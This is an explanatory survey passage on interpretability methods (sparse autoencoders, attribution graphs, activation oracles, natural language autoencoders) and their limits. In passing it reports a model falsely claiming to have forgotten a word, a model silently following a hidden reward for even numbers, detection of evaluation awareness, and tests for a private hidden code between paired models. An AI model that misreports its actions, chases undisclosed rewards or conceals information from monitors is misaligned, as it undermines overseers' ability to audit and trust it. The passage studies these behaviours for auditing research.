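An SAE is a separate, two-layer network. Researchers train it to rebuild a large number of vectors saved from a language model, whose own weights stay fixed. The vectors often come from the residual stream, but Zhang and colleagues note that researchers can also apply SAEs to MLP neurons and to the outputs of attention and MLPs.

The first layer, the encoder, computes a strength for each of F features. The second layer, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

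$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(b_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i\, a_i.$$

As before, $b_i$ reads feature $i$ and $a_i$ represents it. The $c$ terms are learned constants. $F$ is usually many times larger than the number of entries in $x$.

Suppose vectors have two entries and the SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Each reading vector equals its feature's direction, and the constants are 0.

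| Features in the text | Vector | Strengths found | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| Third, at strength 5 | (−3, −4) | 0, 0, 5 | (−3, −4) |
| First at 6 and third at 5 | (3, −4) | 3, 0, 1.4 | (2.16, −1.12) |

The SAE reconstructs the first two vectors exactly, but in the last row the features interfere and the reconstruction error has length 3. Like superposition, the method depends on few features being active at once.

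Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all the saved vectors:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert a_i \rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features for one vector. It includes the length of $a_i$ because otherwise training could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction, without changing the reconstruction.

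The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate strengths. If a single feature with a direction of length 1 has a true strength of 5 and λ is 1, the loss is lowest at a strength of 4.5. A common alternative, the top-k rule, keeps only the k largest strengths for each vector and sets the rest to 0. Because this directly limits the number of active features, training needs no penalty on their strength.

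In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) preferred SAEs to more powerful dictionary learning methods, partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself couldn't access. An SAE's encoder does the same kind of calculation as the first half of an MLP, so it should find roughly the features an MLP could.

### Features in a one-layer transformer

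Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion vectors of neuron activations, and examined one with 4,096 features most closely.

Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and by multiplying its direction by the output matrix to see which tokens it promotes. For a residual-stream feature, this product is $W_U a_i$. If $a_i$ is (1, 0) in the earlier Paris example, each unit of strength adds 2 to the logit of Paris, adds 1 to that of Lyon and subtracts 1 from that of banana, ignoring normalisation. For features made of MLP neurons, researchers multiply by $W_{\text{out}}$ first. The SAE's training uses no information about the model's output, so agreement between the two kinds of evidence is a useful check on the label. In deeper models, multiplying by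 the output matrix has the same problem as the logit lens, because features in early layers mostly affect the output through later layers.

One of the features responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. The feature also raised the scores of tokens that encode Arabic characters. When Bricken and colleagues removed it while the model processed Arabic text, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages rather than specifically to Arabic script.

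Most features aren't as easy to check as this one, so Bricken and colleagues also had an annotator score randomly chosen features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis. In a second test, Anthropic's model Claude used a written description of each feature or neuron to guess which tokens it promoted. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, with 50% expected by chance.

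Huben, Cunningham and colleagues had independently tried the same approach on models with several layers in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). Their features also scored higher on automated measures of interpretability than the alternatives they tested. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* later claimed that ordinary neurons do almost as well, which suggests that the size of the advantage depends on the model and the scoring method.

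To measure how much of the MLP their features captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced its neuron activations with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. The loss rose 21% as much as it would if the MLP were removed, so the features preserved 79% of the MLP's benefit. The largest SAE preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues expect the remaining few per cent to consist of a great many rare features, which may make it much harder to explain than the first 79%.

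### Do the features belong to the model or to the text?

An SAE could find interpretable features simply because text has structure. Even an untrained network gives different tokens different vectors, and an SAE might recover those.

Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries of every weight matrix in their transformer and training an SAE on the shuffled model's vectors. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "file". Others responded to odd subsets of contexts like computer code, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. They concluded that training creates structure in the vectors beyond what the text already contains.

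Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* that automated interpretability scores for SAE features were similar in trained and random transformers. This is consistent with the earlier observation, since a feature that always responds to "file" is easy to describe and so gets a high score. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. The feature's effects on the output are better evidence, because they depend on how the later part of the network uses the feature.

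### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The one-layer model was much simpler than anything people use, and it was unclear whether SAEs would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the network, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

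Each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in the vectors. At 65%, the typical error is 59% ($\sqrt{0.35}$) of the typical distance between a vector and the average vector. Gurnee found in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological* (2024) that replacing a vector in GPT-2 with its reconstruction changed the predictions more than moving the vector the same distance in a random direction.

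About 65% of the largest SAE's features were "dead", meaning they didn't respond to any of 10 million test tokens, which left about 12 million features in use.

Many of the live features responded to abstract properties. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. A "code error" feature responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs. For 82% of a sample of features from the smallest SAE, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the SAE wasn't just reproducing single neurons.

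Templeton and colleagues then tested whether the features affected the output. To hold feature $i$ at a chosen strength $s$, one adds the difference along its direction:

$$h^{\text{new}} = h + (s - f_i)\, a_i.$$

This leaves unchanged the part of the vector that the SAE can't explain. The model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the feature for the bridge was held at ten times its highest normal strength. Raising the code error feature made the model invent an error message for correct code. Making that feature strongly negative led the model to give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the fault. When a feature for addition was switched on, the model answered that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3, and explained that the function computes a sum.

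These effects are specific and fit the labels, and a random direction would be very unlikely to produce them. But the interventions used strengths several times the normal maximum, so they show that the model can respond to a direction in the expected way, but not how much the feature contributes in ordinary text.

To study how the model ordinarily uses its features, Templeton and colleagues removed features that were active at their natural strengths. In one prompt, John says he wants to be alone, and the text continues with "John feels". Removing a feature for a wish to be alone and one for sadness had the largest effects on the difference between the logits of "sad" and "happy". Several of the most strongly active features were less informative, such as one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be".

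Removing features one at a time requires a separate run for each, so the researchers also used an approximation. Let $g$ be the gradient of the logit difference, which measures how fast the difference changes as the vector moves in each direction. The feature's attribution is

$$f_i\, (g \cdot a_i).$$

A feature with a strength of 4 and a dot product of 0.3 has an attribution of 1.2, so removing it should lower the difference by about 1.2. In the cases examined, these estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with the measured effects.

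### Is there one correct list of features?

Larger SAEs find features that smaller ones miss, but they also split some of the smaller ones' features into several. The two larger SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, had a group of features about earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. The smallest also had only one feature for San Francisco, while the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. In the one-layer model, a single feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) became three in the next larger SAE. This splitting suggests that SAEs don't uncover a fixed set of features that the model uses, because a larger SAE would then keep the smaller one's features and only add to them.

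Bricken and colleagues suspect that a model has groups of very similar features, and that a small SAE summarises each group. The right size for an SAE would then depend on how much detail one wants. This is plausible, but it would mean that "the model has a feature for San Francisco" is partly a claim about the SAE.

Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but even in their largest SAE, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. As a rough rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion live features. The researchers thought that the full set of features might be orders of magnitude larger than the set they had found, and that finding them all with current methods would take more computation than training the model had. The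 model may still represent a concept that has no feature of its own in the SAE, since several broader features together can identify a specific thing.

The sparsity penalty causes a subtler problem. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word short" by perpendicular directions of length 1, and both have a strength of 1 whenever the word "short" appears. Using two features adds a penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points along the sum of the two directions rebuilds the vector equally well with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favors an SAE that gives "short" a feature that includes its first letter and keeps the "starts with S" feature off for that word.

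Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) documented this effect in *A is for Absorption*. Features that seemed to detect a word's first letter failed on particular words because a more specific feature had absorbed that information. Such a feature, if used to monitor a model, would work well on most examples and fail on others for no visible reason. The Arabic feature in the one-layer model had similar gaps. It stayed off for the prefix that means "the", and a different Arabic feature activated instead.

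The list of features also depends on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. With 131,000 features and vectors from Llama 3 8B, about 30% of the features were shared. SAEs with the sparsity penalty were more consistent than those with the top-k rule. A feature can still recur, even in a different model. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random start, and its SAE had an Arabic feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature from the first transformer.

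The two results are compatible if some features, such as the Arabic one, are so distinct that almost any SAE will find them, while others each reflect one of many equally good ways to divide up a region. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to break up the vectors rather than as the definitive list of what the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists absorption, duplicate features, dead features and instability between training runs among the main problems with SAEs.

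### Transcoders and attribution graphs

SAE features describe the vector at one layer but don't explain how the model computed it. MLPs aren't linear, so path expansion can't trace a feature back through them.

A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP. It has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the vector that enters the MLP and learns to predict the vector that comes out. Once it's in place, the only non-linear steps are inside the features. If an earlier feature has strength $f_i$ and direction $a_i$, and a later feature at the same position reads the stream with $b_j$, the direct contribution of the first to the second is

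$$f_i\, (b_j \cdot a_i).$$

If the earlier feature has a strength of 4 and the dot product is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the later feature's input. If it acts through an attention head that gives the earlier position weight α, the contribution is $\alpha f_i\, (b_j \cdot W_O W_V a_i)$. Both formulas leave out normalisation, which one can hold fixed at its values from the run.

Templeton and colleagues had warned that models may spread one feature over several layers, so no single layer contains all of it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of all later MLPs.

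An attribution graph applies these formulas to one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features at each position and the possible output tokens, and its arrows show how much each node contributes to another. The transcoder doesn't predict the MLP outputs exactly, so the graph also has error nodes, which add back the difference between each prediction and the true output. With these nodes included and the attention weights fixed at their values from the run, the contributions add up to exactly the original model's values on that prompt. Researchers then delete the weakest nodes and arrows, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

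The exact agreement is partly artificial, because an error node can contribute much of the answer without explaining any of it. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced an 18-layer model's MLPs with their largest transcoder and made no corrections, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original about half the time.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Templeton and colleagues had already looked for intermediate steps with a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a simpler prompt of this kind, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

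The model could reach "Austin" in two steps, by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes, but the direct one was weaker. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that promote the names of capitals in general. Both groups then contributed to features that promote "Austin".

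Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route in the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A model that relied only on a direct association between Dallas and Austin should have still answered "Austin". The result supports the route shown in the graph, in which the model represents the state and uses it to find the capital.

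### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues expected that a model producing one token at a time would write a rhyming line roughly by improvising until the last word and then picking one that rhymes. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that position, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green" instead, the line ended in "green", and the words before it changed to lead up to that ending.

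If the feature had influenced only the last word, the model would have written the same line up to that point and then changed the ending. The earlier words changed too, so the candidate word at the line break affects how the model builds the line. It is fair to call this "planning" if that means only that the model selects a target in advance and writes towards it.

### What the graphs leave out

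These two cases are successes that Lindsey and colleagues chose to present. They estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small part of what the model does. So the cases show that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

Fixed attention weights are one reason for the failures. A graph can show that a head copied "Sally" to the second "Aunt", but not why the head attended to "Sally". When the hard part of a task is finding the right earlier token, this leaves out most of the explanation. Kamath and colleagues tried to fill this gap with the method described earlier, which splits attention scores into pairs of features.

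Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model's answer may depend on a feature having been suppressed. Each graph describes only one prompt, so learning whether the model finds all capitals the way it finds Austin would require making and comparing many graphs.

### Simple probes on practical tasks

If SAE features are the properties a model uses, they should help with practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests. So far, simple probes have usually done at least as well as SAE features on such tasks.

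*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary probes on more than 100 datasets, under conditions that should favour SAEs, such as few examples or unreliable labels. The SAE classifiers sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods didn't consistently improve results. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that a probe on the full vector detected harmful intent in users' messages better than SAE features did, even on types of data it hadn't been trained on. The DeepMind team decided to make SAEs a lower research priority.

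One would expect this if some useful information lies in the SAE's reconstruction error, or in features that have absorbed parts of each other, because a probe on the original vector can use all of that information.

Templeton and colleagues got a different result in 2024 with very few examples. For several concepts, they took the one or few pairs of prompts that had led them to an SAE feature, and subtracted the average vector for one side of the pairs from the average for the other to get a direction. They couldn't interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and steering with them mostly failed, even where steering with the SAE feature had worked. So an SAE may have an advantage when there are very few labelled examples, though the comparison covered only a few cases.

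The better defence of SAEs is that they serve a different purpose from probes, because researchers don't have to choose in advance which features to look for. A probe can only test for the feature its labels describe, which may not be the one the model uses. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a model trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for directions that represent whether a square holds a black or a white piece, but the model instead represented whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

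Another of the researchers' examples is more relevant to auditing AI systems. When they asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it replied that it had. This was false, because the word was still in the text the model could attend to. Just before the answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active, which the researchers say they might not have predicted. When they raised this feature to twice its normal maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget things. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

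Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) state the distinction in their title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. This fits the evidence fairly well. Researchers can use an SAE to discover a property worth tracking, then label examples of it and train a probe. But this defence of SAEs is less ambitious than the original aim, because a tool for generating hypotheses doesn't need to find the model's true features.

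### Features for a whole reply

One difficulty in using SAEs for discovery is the number of features to look through. If 100 features are active on each token, a reply of 1,000 tokens has 100,000 activations, many of them for punctuation, grammar or particular words.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) tried a simple remedy in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic. They averaged the residual-stream vectors over a whole message from the user or the model, and trained an SAE on the averages. Averaging favours properties of the whole message. For example, a feature with a strength of 10 on two tokens out of 100 contributes only 0.2 to the average, while one with a strength of 3 on every token contributes 3.

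They tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model answered 95 (the correct answer is 88). The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

Der and colleagues then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge both kinds of features. It chose the averaged SAE's features over the ordinary SAE's as a complete description of a message 77% of the time. But when it used the features to pick out the right message from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged SAE and 95% with the ordinary one, whose features often contain specific words from the text.

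The evaluation measures how well the features describe a message, but it doesn't show what the model computed. The feature for wrong answers could be active because the model had detected its mistake, or only because its vectors resembled those from other conversations with similar puzzles, in which wrong answers are common. An intervention could help distinguish the two, such as suppressing the feature during the reply and checking whether the answer changes.

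## Training language models to describe vectors in sentences (from 2024)

Since 2024, researchers have tried to get language models to describe vectors in ordinary sentences, to overcome the limits of token lists and sparse autoencoders. A list of tokens can't express how its items relate. For example, a lens could give the top tokens "dog", "cat" and "chased" for both "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", even if the vector records which animal was chasing. Many properties, such as "the user seems to be a beginner", also have no token of their own. Sparse autoencoders can find some of these properties, but someone has to work out what each feature means, and a set of active features still doesn't specify how they fit together.

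### Inserting a vector into another prompt

Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training. A researcher runs a model on a text and saves the vector at some position and layer, then runs the model on a second prompt that asks for a description of a placeholder, such as "Describe x in a few words:". During the second run, a program replaces the vector at the placeholder with the saved one, and the model continues the prompt. If the saved vector came from "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower", the continuation might be "a landmark in Paris".

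Patchscopes inserts vectors into a model that hasn't been trained to interpret vectors supplied this way, so the results vary. In Ma and Wolfinger's test with swapped city names, it worked about half the time in Phi-2 but almost never in Llama 3.1 8B.

As with the Geometric Lens, the later computation can also add facts that weren't in the vector. For example, the description might mention Paris when the vector identifies only the Eiffel Tower. Training doesn't remove this problem, because a language model trained to describe vectors still contains facts of its own.

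### Training on questions with known answers

Training a describer requires vectors paired with correct descriptions, but nobody knows in general what a vector contains. LatentQA, a method by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, avoids this problem by using conversations in which an instruction determines what the assistant will do. In one example, a user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The describer receives a vector from this conversation, along with a question about how the assistant engages the user, and learns to answer that the assistant presents such paradoxes.

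Karvonen and colleagues called such models activation oracles and trained them on a wider range of tasks, including reproducing the text around a vector. This task needs no labels because the text itself is the correct answer, and they found that it improved the oracles' answers to other questions.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles from Claude Opus 4.6 and found them hard to rely on. Rewording a question could raise or lower an oracle's score by 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle made up a reason involving memorable brand names. Oracles trained on two million or more passages of preceding text sometimes tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question.

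A question also gives the oracle a clue. If you ask whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without using the vector. Another limitation is that you have to think of the question first.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), that needs neither questions nor labelled answers. It consists of two language models, each made from a copy of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt in which the vector replaces one token's embedding, and generates a description. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the vector from the description alone. It keeps the copied model's layers up to the one the vector came from and adds a learned linear map with a constant.

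If $h$ is the vector, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the description and $\hat{h}(z)$ is the rebuilt vector, training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2.$$

A sparse autoencoder minimises the same kind of error, but has a list of feature strengths in the middle where an NLA has a few paragraphs of text.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the original vectors as targets. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning because it picks tokens one at a time, and a choice between tokens has no gradient. Suppose it writes four descriptions of one vector, and the reconstructor's errors are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Training makes the first description more probable because its error is below the average of 0.3, and makes the last less probable because its error is above the average.

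This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on text written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read passages cut off at random points and listed the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to write these summaries from the vectors at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to recover the vectors from the summaries. In some early runs without this initial training, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. A penalty during reinforcement learning also discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from its initial style.

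For the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompted Claude to focus on what the model must be "thinking about", so the verbaliser learned to write as if it were reporting thoughts before it received any reward for accuracy. They accept that this introduces unknown biases.

They measured reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average vector and 1 for a perfect one. The warm start reached 0.3 to 0.4, and full training reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

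### A description of a planned rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it writes the second line of a couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same first line, about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and applied an NLA to the vector at the line break. The resulting description was of a humorous verse, probably about a greedy rabbit, with "rabbit" or perhaps "habit" as the likely last word. The model's second line ended in "rabbit".

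But much of the description was false. It quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a sentence about wearing a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt.

To test the part about the rabbit, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and used the difference, $\hat{h}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \hat{h}(z)$, as a steering direction at the line break. When the added vector was at least half as long as the original, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense.

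This direction might just promote the word "mouse", which was in the edited text. A second experiment avoids that problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edit changed only the claim about the reward, so the vector seems to carry information about the reward that affects the choice of number. The model's original preference for even numbers was fragile, though, and didn't recur when the researchers tried the prompt through Anthropic's public interface.

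The descriptions also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained an obvious cue such as "vodka". This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. An oracle could have confirmed the suspicion, but it's hard to see what question would have led to it.

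### Have the two models invented a code?

Because the verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code in which ordinary words carry hidden information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Each change lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and that drop didn't grow during training.

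Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, got a similar result with an NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. When a model outside the pair rewrote a description, the rebuilt vector typically moved only 2.1% as far as it would if the description were swapped for one of a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far. So the descriptions seem to work mostly through their ordinary meaning, although 5% of the rewrites moved the vector more than 25% as far for no visible reason.

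### Identifying a vector without explaining it

A description can be readable and still be wrong about what the vector does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to find the vector. They imagine a description that makes two claims, that the vector responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that it represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If so, deleting the second, or replacing it with a false account of the vector's purpose, would hardly change the score.

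Denamganaï's main experiment supports this for claims about the text. It scores each description by the cosine similarity between the original vector and the one the reconstructor builds from the description. A vector's own description scored higher than descriptions of vectors from other conversations in all 320 comparisons, and the scores identified the right vector among 40 candidates 95.0% of the time.

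Denamganaï then had another model change a single claim in each description, for example replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in a description of a question about trademark compliance. The original version beat the altered ones only 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47.1% to 72.8%), which is compatible with the 50% expected from guessing. The altered descriptions still identified the right vector out of 40 in 94.9% of cases.

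Changing one token in a description barely affects the reconstruction error. The reconstructor typically misses the original vector by about 22 degrees, and changing one token moves the rebuilt vector by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error. By Pythagoras's theorem, the new error is about $\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} = 22.06$ degrees. Using another conversation's description adds nearly 24 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim added 1.78 degrees on average, so the score penalises a change of wording more than a false claim.

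However, the experiment assumes that the original descriptions were true, which Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) give good reason to doubt in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They found that 92.6% of claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, probably the same one, were contradicted or unsupported by the text. If a claim was already false before the edit, even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer either version, which would move the result towards 50%.

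Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that, on average, deleting a true claim about the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which is some evidence that true descriptions give better reconstructions. Šekrst and Geld reply that deleting a false but related claim also did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Both results are what you would expect if the score measures closeness to the right topic, since true claims are usually the closest.

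The rabbit and reward experiments answer the objection better, because the researchers changed a claim and the model's behaviour changed to match. But that evidence comes entirely from the intervention, not from the reconstruction score. Each important claim therefore needs its own experiment, which makes reading descriptions less convenient.

### Does the model suspect a test?

The objection matters most for claims that nobody can check against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness, where a model represents a conversation as a test, in cases where the model hadn't written that it was one. They described the vectors at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if any description indicated a test.

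According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, this happened 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions during coding, on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model with a direction for "this is a test" and fell when they steered against it. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

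So the descriptions respond to something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model could be representing an artificial-looking prompt or benchmark formatting, without any belief that it is being tested, and all three results would look the same.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat the rates as the model's degree of belief, and recommend using them only to compare conditions. More generally, they advise using descriptions to form hypotheses and checking these with other methods. This works well for faults like the switch to Russian, whose cause could be found in the training data, but less well for hidden goals, which an auditor may have no independent way to check.

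### Does the description come from the vector or the text?

The verbaliser may also reconstruct the model's input text from the vector and then describe that text. Jakkli and colleagues call this text inversion. Such a description would be useless to anyone who already has the transcript.

A high reconstruction score can't rule this out, because the model computed the vector from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that many of the texts are too long to fit in a description, which has fewer than 500 tokens. But a short quotation may be enough for a high score. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text and no description. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read the vectors at those 12 positions. That NLA's descriptions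 copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA, which reads a single vector.

In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions contain information that isn't in the text by keeping the text fixed and changing the model. They used versions of a model that had been further trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow", depending on the version) without ever writing it. They gave all the versions the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and applied an NLA trained only on the original model. Where the text was identical, the description contained the version's own secret word at 12–25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%.

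Text inversion can't explain this, since the same text led to different words. An NLA's descriptions can therefore contain information that isn't in the text, though the result doesn't show how much of an ordinary description comes from the text.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead changed the vectors directly, using the arithmetic word2vec is known for. They took middle-layer vectors for three words, calculated combinations such as king − man + woman, and had natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for four open models describe the results. At the position of the word itself, the expected fourth word (here, queen) appeared in 80–87% of descriptions, more often than any of the three input words, and the subtracted word almost never appeared.

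The verbaliser could write the input words, which the word2vec test had excluded. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also looked separately at analogies where the description of the third word alone ("woman" in the example) never contained the answer. In these cases, 77–82% of descriptions of the combined vector still contained it. This is good evidence that the descriptions follow the vector, though finding the right word is much easier than explaining what the model does with it.

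### Confabulated descriptions

Confabulation means adding invented details to an otherwise relevant description. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to a text about Korean historical records, the description cited specific royal annals that the text didn't mention. Like this one, false claims were usually close to the topic. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once.

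The reconstruction reward can encourage such details. A description that names the wrong Korean chronicle still moves the rebuilt vector towards Korean history, so it can get a higher reward than a vaguer, true one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues reran the method on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released, 76–93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted. This measure may be too strict, because the judge saw only the text before the vector and could count a correct prediction about the next words as unsupported. The same descriptions were still useful, since another model given a description and ten possible continuations picked the right continuation 97–99% of the time.

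Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstructor having to produce a single vector. Suppose a vector of length 1 is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and is accurately described only as "horizontal". The description rules out half the possibilities, but the average of the remaining two, left and right, is zero. Any single guess of length 1 therefore has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no description.

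An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector along with the description, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the description "horizontal" is enough for the reconstructor to recover "right", so the verbaliser gets a reward for it. This may reduce confabulation because guessing at a specific detail adds less reward.

| Model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard NLA | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
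|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The classification scores measure how well another model could identify properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, from the description alone. Flow-NLA made fewer unsupported claims with little change in these scores, but most of its claims were still unsupported. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may have contributed to the improvement.

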